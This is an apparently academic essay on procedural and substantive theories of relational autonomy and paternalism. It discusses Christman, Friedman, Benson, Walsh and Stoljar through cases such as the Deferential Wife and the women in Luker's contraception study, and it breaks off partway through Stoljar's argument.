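# Procedural and Substantive Relational Autonomy, and the Interventions Each Permits

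## Autonomy, paternalism and the disputed cases

Autonomy is self-government. A person is autonomous when she chooses and acts on motives and values that are her own, rather than ones someone has manipulated her into holding. The idea appears throughout modern moral and political philosophy, especially in the work of Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and their successors, and writers on medical ethics, education and civil liberties rely on it. Philosophers, most of them feminist, developed relational theories of autonomy to explain how upbringing, other people and oppression affect whether a choice is a person's own.

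Philosophers use the word "autonomous" to make two claims that are easily confused. One is that a woman does in fact govern herself. The other is that she has a right to make the decision, which others may not override. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists as the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. The capacity and the condition fall under the first claim, and the rights, which concern what others owe her, fall under the second. Even the right may depend on other people, since according to *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, a person's sovereign authority over her choices rests partly on others' recognising that she has it.

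Liberal philosophers usually derive a person's right to make her own decisions from the fact that she is autonomous. As John Christman (2022) describes this view in *Autonomy, Respect, and Joint Deliberation*, respect for her autonomy obliges others not to interfere, to defer to her on decisions that concern only herself, and to accept in some sense the values she holds, even when they judge those values self-destructive. This inference seems safe, but the reverse inference, that others may overrule an adult because she fails some test of self-government, needs an extra premise. Much of the dispute over relational autonomy is about that premise.

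Self-government seems to come in degrees, but Christman (2014) argues in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism* that if autonomy is what bars interference, it must be all or nothing, because the bar itself cannot vary in degree. This requires a threshold, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies by distinguishing basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. A person has basic autonomy if she is responsible for her actions, independent and able to speak for herself; ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody attains. Basic autonomy has to cover most adults, but the entry makes exceptions for people with debilitating pathologies and people under oppressive and constricting conditions. The exception for oppression is important because it covers the people whose choices are in dispute.

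Local autonomy is autonomy in a particular choice, and global autonomy is autonomy in the direction of one's life as a whole. Diana Meyers calls these "episodic" and "programmatic" autonomy. An addicted smoker may run her life well and still be unable to refuse the next cigarette. Meyers holds that oppressive upbringing damages mainly programmatic autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains. Conversely to the smoker, a girl who has learned to see marriage and motherhood as the only serious options may become very good at particular decisions without ever having weighed the large ones.

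### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person, or withholding help or information, without her consent and for her own good. Christman identifies three elements. The first is the motive, which must be solely or mainly concern for the person's good. The second is the kind of interference, which includes preventing her from acting and withholding information or resources that would let her act as she intends. The third is her condition, meaning what she knows, how voluntarily she acts, and whether she is autonomous, either in general or in this choice.

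Withholding information can be paternalistic, so paternalism does not require physical interference. A doctor acts paternalistically if she does not tell her patient about a risky treatment because she fears the patient would unwisely choose it. If she keeps quiet to save the hospital money, her silence may be worse, but it is not paternalism. If she has both reasons, Christman would call this "impure" paternalism.

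Paternalism is soft when it is justified by some impairment of the person's knowledge or voluntariness. For example, a soft paternalist might knock a glass from a man's hand because the man does not know it contains solvent, and expect him to be grateful a moment later. On Christman's definition, the impairment is temporary and the person would consent once it had passed. Paternalism is hard when no such impairment exists, as when the man knows what is in the glass and wants to drink it. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, describes the hard paternalist as overriding a choice voluntary enough to be genuinely the person's own.

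Weak paternalism gives a person better means to the ends she already has, while strong paternalism overrides those ends. A guard who pulls a traveller off the wrong train and puts her on the one to the town she wants is a weak paternalist. A strong paternalist would send her to a different town because the air there is healthier. Christman summarises the standard liberal position as tolerating paternalism that is both weak and soft, preferring indirect measures to direct ones, and generally rejecting hard paternalism. Coons and Weber note in *Paternalism* that Feinberg doubted whether soft paternalism is paternalism at all.

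Writers define these labels differently. Coons and Weber warn that some call paternalism soft when it imposes no values or ends on its target, which is close to what Christman means by weak. The usage of Serene Khader, the leading critic of several relational theories, is more likely to mislead. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), she uses "hard" for paternalism that attaches high costs to a person's chosen course of action. If a nurse locks the ward door on a delirious patient, the paternalism is soft for Christman because the patient is impaired, but hard for Khader because the patient cannot leave. A doctor who quietly removes one leaflet from a clear-headed patient's folder is a hard paternalist by Christman's definition and probably not by Khader's. So when Khader urges feminists to be wary of hard paternalism, she means coercion and penalties, whatever the mental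 state of the people subjected to them.

### How feminists came to rebuild autonomy

Feminist philosophers at first distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to presuppose a "self-made man" who is self-sufficient, detached from others and reasons without emotion. John Rawls's theory of justice was an obvious example, since it imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, their talents or even their idea of a good life. If being autonomous means being free of attachments, and being a woman means valuing them, then women lose the social and political standing that comes with being called autonomous.

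Many feminists returned to the concept of autonomy because they needed it to understand oppression. If a woman wants her own subordination, one needs an account of which wants are a person's own to say what has gone wrong, if anything has. The revised concept dropped self-sufficiency. Annette Baier described persons as heirs to the people who formed and cared for them, and Jennifer Nedelsky argued that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and lovers enable people to become autonomous. But Khader points out that the new theories had to account both for how oppressed people absorb the norms behind the order that subjugates them and for how they negotiate with that order and resist it. A theory that covers only the absorption of norms makes oppressed people look like dupes.

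Relational theorists disagree about what makes a choice or a chooser autonomous. On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if it passes a test of reflection or endorsement. Marilyn Friedman's test is whether the person has endorsed her desire on reflection. Christman's, in his later work, is whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it arose. Such accounts are content-neutral, meaning that they place no limit on what an autonomous person may value or choose. Strong substantive accounts limit this directly. On these accounts a preference for subservience, for example, cannot be autonomous, and in Natalie Stoljar's version this is because the norms behind such preferences are false. Weak substantive accounts, of which Paul Benson's is the best known, require a value-laden attitude to oneself, such as a sense of one's own worth, but do not restrict the choice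 itself.

Theorists also disagree about how social relations bear on autonomy. On a causally relational theory, they help or hinder autonomy but are not part of its definition, whereas on a constitutively relational theory, certain relations or conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana gives the example, retold by Khader, of two housewives who endorse a submissive role and came to endorse it through the same psychological processes, but one of them lives in a society that offers no way out. On a causal theory, the two women are equally autonomous because their social conditions have left them in the same state of mind, but on a constitutive theory, the woman with no way out can be less autonomous.

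Both procedural and substantive theories can be either causal or constitutive. Friedman's theory is procedural and causal. Andrea Westlund's is content-neutral but constitutive, because she holds that autonomy consists partly in a readiness to answer to other people for one's commitments, whatever the commitments are. A weak substantive theory is causal if it requires self-respect and treats other people's contempt merely as something that tends to destroy it, but constitutive if it defines the required attitude by reference to other people, as Benson's does.

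Strong substantive theories are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them all as constitutive, because they require the content of an autonomous preference to match something outside the person, such as what is morally permissible or correct. Khader treats the content of a preference as internal to the person and reserves "socially constitutive" for theories that build features of the social order into autonomy. She would not count Westlund's readiness to answer either, since a disposition is also internal. Her narrower usage is more helpful for discussing paternalism, because it singles out the theories on which a new law or a new job market could change whether a woman is autonomous without changing anything in the woman. Some defenders of these theories call only them "relational autonomy", and Khader does the same in her title.

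### A wife, a student, a fox and Vasanti

The Deferential Wife, an example invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill, buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains his guests, makes love when he is in the mood, and moves to a new city for his job, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She does not do this in exchange for concessions on other matters. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Hill (2012), in *Servility and self-respect*, was puzzled that something seemed morally defective about such a woman although she sacrificed only her own interests. He concluded, and restates in *Self-respect reconsidered* (Hill, 2012), that a servile person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights, either because she does not know she has them or because she values them too little.

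Theorists of autonomy adopted the example of the wife because she is so contented. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly, and Westlund observes that the wife seems to do this. Susan Babbitt argues instead that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self.

Benson's student is a less extreme case, and perhaps more troubling for that reason. She is eighteen, excels at college, has many friends and leads an active life. She also regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape. Nobody forces her to. Plausibly, she has absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a woman's worth depends on her appearance, and would not want all these treatments without it. Her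 case shows why local autonomy needs to be distinguished from global autonomy. She appears to direct most of her life capably, and the doubt is only about how she treats her appearance, whereas the wife's deference affects nearly everything she does.

Philosophers often call such wants adaptive preferences, meaning preferences adjusted to poor or unjust options, often without the person noticing. The standard example is Jon Elster's fox, who stops wanting some grapes because he cannot reach them. Elster had a narrow mechanism in mind, in which the fox loses a desire he once had through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Elster distinguished this from learning, deliberately shaping one's character, and manipulation by others. Learning tends to last, whereas an adaptive preference can reverse when the options change, as with a person who prefers the city while in the city and the country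 while in the country.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, objects that this account covers too many cases. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people who start with such hopes scale them down to what they can achieve, and are often better off for it. She argues that explaining why such an adjustment is harmless in a would-be singer but deplorable in a serf who never aspires to political equality requires a theory of what people have a right to. She also thinks the account covers too few cases, since many deprived women never had the relevant desire in the first place. Here she draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In that survey, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, who as a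 group tended to be particularly deprived. Because the survey measured how people rated their health and not what they chose, it is better evidence of lowered expectations than of altered preferences.

Vasanti, a woman Nussbaum met in India, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot, a consequence of depending on men and of having left her own family for her husband's. Unlike the fox, she never stopped minding, but she lacked the idea that her husband was violating her rights. She also had practical reasons to stay, including, until his vasectomy, the hope of having children, and Nussbaum hesitates to call her putting up with the abuse a "preference". Vasanti eventually left, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Her change of mind shows that her earlier resignation was not fixed, but it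 does not prove that the choice to stay was not her own, since people often come to reject what they once chose freely.

Uma Narayan proposes that a normal adult's choice is autonomous if the person has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has literally coerced them. The wife and the student clearly meet this test. Vasanti's case is less clear, because her husband's violence may itself have been coercion. Narayan wants to restrain the state, and she has in mind women such as the Sufi Pirzadi of India, who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and mobility, but they value the modesty and standing it brings. Most feminist theorists of autonomy find Narayan's test too weak, because it does not allow for the possibility that oppressive norms damage self-government without causing such impairment or involving literal coercion.

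A more demanding test of autonomy raises a problem that Narayan avoids. If the wife's failure to pass it counts as an impairment, steering her away from her husband's wishes begins to look like soft paternalism, which liberals already tolerate. But it fits that category poorly, because her condition is not temporary and we cannot know whether she would ever consent. *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions* (2009) presses this worry against constitutively relational theories in particular, arguing that if autonomy requires standing in certain social relations, it can no longer be used to identify who should be protected from hard paternalism.

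Christman distinguishes respecting autonomy, which means treating it as a limit on what one may do to a person, from valuing it, which can mean acting to bring it about. A friend who values the wife's autonomy might act without interfering, by arguing with her, asking what she herself would like, or telling her about a job. The same friend might also hide a letter from the husband, and a government might forbid the arrangement. Which of these may they do if she does not choose her deference autonomously?

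## Procedural accounts: Christman and Friedman on reflection

Harry Frankfurt bases his account of autonomy on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict wants the drug, but he may also want to stop wanting it. If he gives in to the craving anyway, he does not seem to be in control of what he does. Frankfurt holds that a desire is autonomous when the person identifies with it wholeheartedly at this higher level. On his account, autonomy depends only on how a person's motives are arranged now, not on how she came to have them.

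Frankfurt's account ignores how a person came to have her desires, which exposes it to an objection about manipulation. Suppose a hypnotist plants in a woman a desire to spend her life answering his letters, along with wholehearted approval of that desire. Her motives now fit together as well as anyone's, so on Frankfurt's account she governs herself, although the hypnotist really governs her. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, describes such people as manipulated "all the way down" and retells a version of the objection by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, works long hours because she is devoted to her profession. Her colleague Beth prefers a rounded life, until their dean secretly has her brain altered so that her values match Ann's exactly. If Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, the difference must lie in their pasts, because the two women are now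 psychologically alike.

### Christman's two tests

John Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, judges a desire by how it formed, partly for this reason and partly to avoid a regress. If a desire is mine only because I approve of it through a higher desire, one can ask what makes the higher desire mine, and so on without end. Christman imagines a woman whose culture has taught her that women should aspire only to serve their husbands, however unhappy or abused they are. She then finds herself in a society full of opportunities for women, with a husband who abuses her but tells her she can leave any time she wants. She stays because she still wants what her upbringing taught her to want. Christman treats her as unfree, even though nothing outside her holds her back, because her upbringing did not let her weigh her values against reasonable alternatives as she acquired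 them.

In this first version of his test, which he published in slightly different forms in 1990 and 1991, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the processes that produced the desire.
2. She did not resist those processes when she attended to them, or would not have resisted if she had attended to them.
3. Her lack of resistance does not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
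4. Her judgements in this reflection, and the desires she ends up with, are minimally rational.

Most people rarely think about where their desires came from, so the second condition usually depends on what a person would have done. Christman gives the example of his own wish to sleep. He would rather go on working, and no amount of information about his body would stop him being tired, so the wish is not autonomous. The third condition requires the absence of influences such as drugs and emotional stress. This also stops the regress, because the person does not have to make a further choice at a higher level. The fourth condition rules out manifest contradictions among a person's beliefs and desires, but not false beliefs, so a wife who wrongly expects her husband to reform can still be autonomous in staying. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes a related version of the test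 in which Christman also excludes self-deception.

The first test gives a clear answer about some adaptive preferences. Christman thinks a slave's chains still restrain her, however contented she has become, if she stopped wanting freedom only because of them and would have resisted the change if she could. He contrasts her with a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave it. If somebody now chains the door, the monk loses no freedom, because he gave up the desire to leave before anything stopped him. Elster's fox resembles the slave, at least if he would have resisted the change in his tastes had he noticed it.

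Christman kept revising the test for almost two decades. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires and extended the account to values, character traits and other psychological states. He made a larger change to what the person must not reject. On the first test, she must not reject the process that produced her desire, so the autonomy of a woman in love depends on her attitude to how she came to be in love, not on whom she loves. But people often deplore a process and are glad of its result. A pianist may think her parents were cruel to lock her in with the piano every afternoon, and that she would have fought them had she understood what they were doing, and still love to play. On the first test, her love of playing is not autonomous.

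Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, avoids this result by asking about the trait itself in light of its history. On his account, someone who finds her upbringing too restrictive but accepts how she turned out is autonomous. He contrasts her with a committed revolutionary who discovers that she is so devoted to the cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it was not autonomous even before she found out.

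*Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the full second version from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. The person must be competent, meaning that she can form effective intentions based on the value in question and can reflect on it critically. The value must also be authentic, meaning that if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of how she came to hold it, she would not be alienated from it and nothing would be distorting her reflection. Christman describes alienation as a strong reaction in which the person feels constricted by the trait, as if by an outside force, and wants to repudiate it. His examples of distortion include drugs, torture, intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limits her chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions.

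How much rejection amounts to alienation is not quite settled. In Christman's wording, as Quante quotes it, the alienated person both feels and judges that the value has no place in a life story she can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the test more strictly, so that either a negative judgement or a negative feeling is enough for alienation. A woman who has concluded that her deference is wrong but is comfortable with it passes the test in Christman's wording and fails it on the stricter reading.

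Christman preferred non-alienation to Frankfurt's identification because "identifying" with a trait can mean two things. It may mean merely admitting that one has the trait, which is too weak, since the unwilling addict admits that he is an addict. Or it may mean endorsing the trait without reservation, which is too strong, because most people have mixed feelings about much of their character and we do not think them less self-governing for it. Quante replies that alienation is just as ambiguous. If mild alienation destroys autonomy, Christman's test is about as demanding as the one he rejected. If only deep alienation does, the test excludes only people so divided that they cannot present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others, and Quante finds that too lenient. Christman's descriptions support the lenient reading, so he has to accept that considerable unhappiness with one's character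 is compatible with autonomy. That seems right to me for ordinary adults, but less so for someone whose unhappiness stops just short of a breakdown.

 

Christman argues that the capacity for reflection is not enough, because a person might never use it and act happily on traits she would find unacceptable if she did. Clear reflection is not enough either, since an addict may see exactly what is wrong with his life and be unable to change it. So Christman asks what the person would think if she reflected, and adds that she must be able to alter whatever she would reject. The difficulty with this hypothetical test is that, as Quante points out, an onlooker has to imagine the reflection if the person has not done it herself, and one who dislikes her choice may too readily imagine that she would come to dislike it too.

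### Friedman's endorsement

In her 2003 book *Autonomy, Gender, Politics*, Marilyn Friedman makes autonomy depend on whether a person has actually endorsed the desires she acts on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman thinks that reflection can end in wholehearted commitment to a desire, wholehearted repudiation of it, or something half-hearted. A person who acts on desires she has endorsed acts on her deepest commitments and is autonomous. The reflection need not be conscious or deliberate, and emotions can be a way of attending to what one values. A farmer who has never asked himself whether he likes farming, but whose heart sinks whenever he thinks of selling up, may have done all the reflecting that autonomy requires.

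Mackenzie, reviewing *Autonomy, Gender, and Politics*, explains that for Friedman it does not matter how a person's values arose, provided that she can reflect on them free from coercion and manipulation. By this standard, the woman whose hypnotist planted both her desire and her approval of it is not autonomous. Beth's case is harder because nobody interferes when she reflects on her new working hours, yet the dean chose the values she reflects with. Christman considers how a person's values arose, so he has a more direct reason than Friedman to deny that Beth is autonomous.

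Friedman sets a very low threshold for autonomy: "practically any self-reflective reaffirmation will do" (quoted in Mackenzie). She applies this to a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. The woman may think she has no other feasible option and have adjusted her preferences to her situation without noticing. Friedman grants that a person's reflections under such coercive conditions are a less reliable guide to what she really cares about. But they can still be accurate, and if the marriage norms are what this woman cares about most deeply, her preference to stay is autonomous. She may even see that staying will damage her future autonomy, but value that autonomy less than her faith. Friedman claims only that the choice is the woman's own, which does not imply that it is good for her or that the police should leave her husband alone.

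Friedman thinks this woman could be more autonomous. In her view, people who reject "autonomy-devaluing norms" altogether are more autonomous than people who endorse such norms and merely meet the threshold. Her account is therefore content-neutral about whether a person is autonomous but not about how autonomous she is. Mackenzie finds a related tension in the book. Friedman values autonomy because it helps women recognise and resist norms that harm them, yet almost any reaffirmation satisfies her test, even one that involves no criticism of norms. Mackenzie suggests a low threshold for political rights, including the right not to be treated paternalistically, and a more demanding standard for autonomy as a personal ideal. This would resolve most of the tension, provided nobody uses the demanding standard to decide whom to overrule.

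### The wife and the student

*Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020) quotes details from Hill's description of the Deferential Wife that matter for these tests. The wife readily agrees with feminists that women are mentally and physically equal to men, if not superior. But she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of doing it well. If told that she believes this only because her mother and her church taught her to, she would probably answer that they taught her well. She would then pass both of Christman's tests, unless her upbringing had left her unable to question what she learned, which Hill does not discuss. So the wife may be autonomous while Christman's immigrant, who wants much the same life, is not, because the immigrant's upbringing kept her from considering alternatives.

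The wife is also autonomous by Friedman's test. She has heard the case against her way of life and reaffirmed it, which is more than the threshold requires, although her deference keeps her from the higher degrees of autonomy. Friedman and Christman could disagree about a different wife who had never reflected on her marriage in any way but would be content with it if she did. She would pass Christman's hypothetical test but not yet Friedman's.

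The student's case is less predictable. She feels bad about her looks, but that is not yet alienation in Christman's sense, because she rejects her appearance, not her wish to improve it. Suppose she takes a course on the history of the cosmetics industry. She may come to feel that advertisers have fooled her, in which case her wish for the treatments was not autonomous. Or she may find the course interesting and still want the treatments, in which case it probably was. On Friedman's test, the answer depends on whether she has already endorsed the wish, and if she is half-hearted about it, the low threshold suggests that she passes. Neither philosopher can settle the case just from the fact that beauty norms are oppressive. They need to know how this student regards her wish, and the obvious way to find out is to talk to her.

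### The case for content-neutrality

Procedural theorists think the alternatives to their test are worse, although many readers will feel that any test the Deferential Wife can pass must be faulty. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (2024) lists their worries that accounts with built-in values may impose a conception of the good, count women in traditional roles as non-autonomous, and justify coercion or disrespect.

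One argument for neutrality is that people live very different lives. An account that required everyone to hold feminist values would face much the same complaint that feminists once made about the self-made man. On a content-neutral account, a woman can be autonomous whether she keeps or leaves the religion of her birth, and whether she builds her life around dependants or herself. Diana Meyers applies this even to female genital cutting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she notes that some women conclude that cultural tradition, or marriage and children, matter more than bodily integrity, and she thinks there is far too little consensus to say that such women never choose autonomously.

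Christman also argues from the difference between governing oneself (self-rule) and governing oneself correctly (right-rule). He was answering an early paper in which Paul Benson argued that a free agent must be able to criticise her actions by the relevant normative standards. Christman asks us to imagine two people who commit similar wrongs, one deliberately and the other in mindless obedience to a hypnotist. The first has something valuable that the second lacks, control of her own life, although she uses it badly. He adds that philosophers still disagree about the foundations of morality, and that people decide whether someone acted freely without waiting for them to agree. This is a strong reason not to make autonomy depend on correct values in general. It is weaker against someone who wants to exclude only a few values, such as a belief in one's own inferiority, about which there is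 much less disagreement.

Christman also argues that for any desire, however slavish, we can imagine circumstances in which a person would have good reason to have it, so its content cannot be what makes it non-autonomous. For example, a novice might cultivate obedience because she wants to belong to a religious order. But a critic can accept this and reply that the novice values obedience only as a means. The Deferential Wife seems to value serving her husband for its own sake, and Christman's argument does not show that she can do so autonomously.

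Isaiah Berlin made the argument that bears most directly on paternalism. He feared that rulers would claim to know what people's "real" selves wanted and would then bully them in the name of their own freedom. Christman replies that his account gives such rulers little help. To show that a woman fails his rationality condition, an official would have to know more than she does about how her beliefs and desires fit together, which is practically impossible. This reply is less reassuring about a husband or a therapist than about an official, because they may know her mind well enough to make the claim sound credible.

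Neutrality also protects people's standing in public debate. If we deny a religious woman's autonomy because of her beliefs, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, we imply that she has no authentic voice in discussing whether such beliefs are valid, and so prejudge a question that a free society has to settle by deliberation.

Friedman also argues from respect. She says that if the two kinds of account are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the content-neutral one, because a demanding account will lead us to regard more people as failures and to respect fewer. Daventry objects that we do not choose other theories this way, since nobody rejects a moral theory for being disrespectful to the people it counts as immoral. She considers and rejects six explanations of why it might be disrespectful to deny that oppressed people are autonomous, including that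 the denial authorises paternalism. She is right that we cannot work out what autonomy is by considering respect. But Friedman uses respect only as a tie-breaker, and her claim that people will treat those they consider non-autonomous with less respect is a prediction about behaviour, which conceptual analysis cannot confirm or refute.

### Benson's objection

Benson argued in 1991 that Christman's test fails in the cases that most trouble feminists. The student has absorbed the beauty norm so deeply that it would also shape her opinion of how she absorbed it. She would not have resisted the process if she had watched it, because by then she would have thought that learning to look after one's appearance was just part of growing up. The revised test is open to the same objection. Killmister illustrates it with Meredith, a young woman whose older partner says he would find her more attractive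 with larger breasts. After reflecting, she decides to have implants. If patriarchal norms have shaped Meredith thoroughly enough, she may endorse both the decision and the upbringing behind it.

Killmister nevertheless thinks the objection is misguided. If Meredith would endorse her desire after full reflection, anyone who says the desire is still not hers must be comparing her with a true self that existed before society shaped her. Most of Christman's critics do not believe in such a self. Killmister distinguishes two cases. If society has indoctrinated Meredith only in part, she can assess the beauty norms against the rest of her values, and if they survive, they have become hers. If it has indoctrinated her completely, it has not suppressed any other self, and we should accept that her values could in principle be autonomous.

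The reply works well for the student, who has plenty of other values against which to judge her wish for treatments, but much less well for someone whose values all come from the same oppressive source. Killmister also does not think it fully rescues Christman. Christman says that manipulation undermines autonomy, but he does not explain what counts as manipulation, so we cannot tell what further facts about Meredith would settle her case.

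Christman could appeal instead to his condition about distorted reflection. If a girl's school taught her never to question men, her later contentment proves nothing. The condition does not cover the student, however, because she excels at college and nobody has stopped her asking questions. Christman might extend it by counting beauty norms as a distortion, but then he would have to explain why they distort reflection when a love of learning, which children also absorb from adults, does not. If his answer is that beauty norms are bad, he has stopped being neutral. (Natalie Stoljar argues that his test is not neutral even as it stands.)

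Mele tries to identify the wrong kind of history without relying on the person's own opinion of it. According to Killmister, Mele holds that a person is not autonomous with respect to an attitude if someone or something instilled it by bypassing her capacity for self-control and she is now practically unable to shed it. He makes exceptions if she arranged the bypassing herself or has other, uncompelled attitudes that support the new one. This gives the right answer about Beth. But small children have little self-control, and they acquire some of their most lasting attitudes, including respect for evidence and reasons, in ways that bypass it. Killmister concludes that Mele would have to count those attitudes as compelled too, although nobody could govern herself without them.

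Meyers offers procedural theorists a more practical answer by looking at the skills that reflection requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view that autonomous people use a repertoire of skills to discover, define and direct themselves, and that oppressive upbringing can damage those skills. She praises education programmes on genital cutting that invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, or to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. The programmes did not tell the women what to conclude. Such programmes would help a woman with poor skills, but Benson's student may have excellent skills and still want the treatments.

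Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, defends the procedural approach while conceding much of Benson's point. She describes a woman who chooses crippling stilettos although she understands the gender norms and economic forces behind the choice, and may even market the shoes for a living. The woman is not alienated from her choice, so Christman's test does not detect the forces that prompted it. Walsh replaces non-alienation with dialogical reflection, the ability to engage with perspectives other than one's own, an idea she takes from Andrea Westlund. Walsh assesses competence and dialogical reflection at many points, from when the person acquired the preference through to her future.

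Walsh's main example is a young woman who chooses to study nursing. She listens to advice but sometimes rejects it, has considered other subjects and is comfortable with the influences on her, so her choice looks autonomous when she makes it. Years earlier, though, her family applauded her for helping with a sick sibling, her school counsellor steered her towards nursing, and most of the nurses she saw were women. She may have been much less able to consider anything else then. Walsh concludes that the later choice may well be autonomous, but that its history affects how autonomous it is. Similarly, the student may be able to defend her beauty treatments at eighteen, although she could not have questioned the norm at eleven, when she first learned to dislike her face.

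A deferential wife can be autonomous on this account if she recognises deference as a choice and can seriously consider alternatives. She is not autonomous if she defers mechanically, or if every explanation she gives ultimately rests on her husband's opinions, religious dogma or social pressure. Hill's wife is a borderline case because she responds to feminists, but with a received doctrine about women's proper role.

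Walsh admits that her approach is messy and yields no clear-cut degree of autonomy for any choice. A further problem is that almost everyone does badly at the early points on the timeline. A girl whose parents are surgeons and who never imagined being anything else had no more chance to consider alternatives than the future nurse. To explain why the nurse's history is more worrying, Walsh has to add that the pressures on her belong to a pattern that disadvantages women as a group. This is a judgement about society, not the value of nursing, so her account can remain neutral about what women choose. Her account also suggests that reformers should start with the school counsellor and not interfere with the nurse's studies.

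## Strong substantive accounts: Stoljar on false norms, Oshana on circumstances

Critics of procedural theories usually describe a woman who passes the test but does not seem to govern herself, and procedural theorists usually respond by adding a condition. Natalie Stoljar argued in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000) that further conditions of this kind will not solve the problem. Her argument has four steps:

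1. Preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous.
2. Some women who risk an unwanted pregnancy act on preferences of this kind.
3. These women satisfy the conditions that procedural theorists have proposed.
4. Procedural conditions are therefore not enough for autonomy, and a theory must also restrict the content of autonomous preferences.

Stoljar calls the first step the "feminist intuition". She says many feminists make this judgement about such cases, and she thinks a theory of autonomy ought to explain it. Rodríguez Apólito (2020) points out in *Limiting Heteronomy* that Stoljar grants that a procedural theory can allow people to depend on one another and to value doing so. She objects instead that such a theory fails to detect some of the ways oppression shapes what people want. Friedman would reject the first step, since on her account a woman can endorse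 oppressive norms and still be autonomous. Stoljar therefore needs cases in which the intuition is hard to resist.

The word "influenced" also covers people who resist a norm. A waitress who campaigns against a rule that waitresses must wear high heels is influenced by norms of femininity, because without them she would have nothing to campaign against. Rodríguez Apólito finds Stoljar unclear about such people and thinks her early work implies that even their resistance is not autonomous. The intuition is much more plausible if it covers only preferences that depend on accepting the norm, and Stoljar's explanation of her cases fits this narrower reading.

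### The women in Luker's study

Stoljar takes her cases from *Taking Chances* (1975), the sociologist Kristin Luker's study of women in California who had unwanted pregnancies and decided to have abortions. The women were middle-class, had some education and were not particularly young. They seemed well adjusted, and they could have obtained contraceptives and used them properly. Luker interviewed them in the early 1970s to find out why they had not. Earlier researchers had tended to blame such women's characters, describing them as immature, dependent and lacking in self-esteem. Luker concluded that her subjects were "both reasonable and logical given their own definition of the situation".

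*Revisiting a contraceptive risk-taking model* (Askelson, Spies and colleagues, 2010) summarises Luker's theory in four steps. A woman weighs the costs and benefits of using contraceptives, and then those of becoming pregnant. She also estimates how likely she is to become pregnant and how easily she could end the pregnancy. For example, an unmarried woman might be able to get the pill from her doctor, but taking it every day would mean admitting to herself, and perhaps to her flatmates, that she is planning to have sex. A pregnancy would frighten her, but it would show that she is fertile and might persuade her boyfriend to marry her. If she also thinks that pregnancy is unlikely and abortion is available, she may decide to have sex without contraception.

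Askelson and colleagues tested most of this theory, leaving out the step about abortion, in a telephone survey of 696 women aged 18 to 30. Luker's factors, together with the women's past use of contraceptives, age and education, accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in whether they intended to use contraceptives in future. Women who thought an unintended pregnancy would be bad were more likely to intend to use them, which supports Luker's view that women weigh costs and benefits. But the survey did not test why a woman gives a particular cost or benefit the weight she does, which is the question that interests Stoljar.

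Stoljar attributes the weights to norms. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, lists the norms Stoljar finds in the interviews: women should not have active sex lives; it is unseemly for them to plan or initiate sex; sex before marriage is wrong; pregnancy and childbearing make a woman more worthy; a woman is worth marrying only if she can have children; and it is normal for her to bargain for marriage by proving her fertility to a man or his family.

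These norms differ in kind. "Childbearing makes a woman more worthy" is a claim about value, and Stoljar can call it false. "It is normal to bargain for marriage by proving one's fertility" could also describe how people in a certain place behave. That description might be true, so a woman who relies on it may not be mistaken.

### Five procedural conditions

Stoljar tests the women against five conditions drawn from procedural theories and concludes that they satisfy all five. Luker's interviews make it fairly easy to see why.

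The counterfactual condition, Christman's original one, requires that the person would not have resisted the formation of her desire if she had attended to it. A girl whose mother teaches her that nice girls do not plan for sex will probably regard this as a lesson in good manners, and so see nothing to resist. The coherence condition requires a person's preferences to fit together. The women's wishes to avoid pregnancy and to avoid a bad reputation conflicted, but they ranked them and acted on the ranking. According to Rodríguez Apólito, Stoljar stresses how thoroughly they assessed the medical, biological, economic and social drawbacks.

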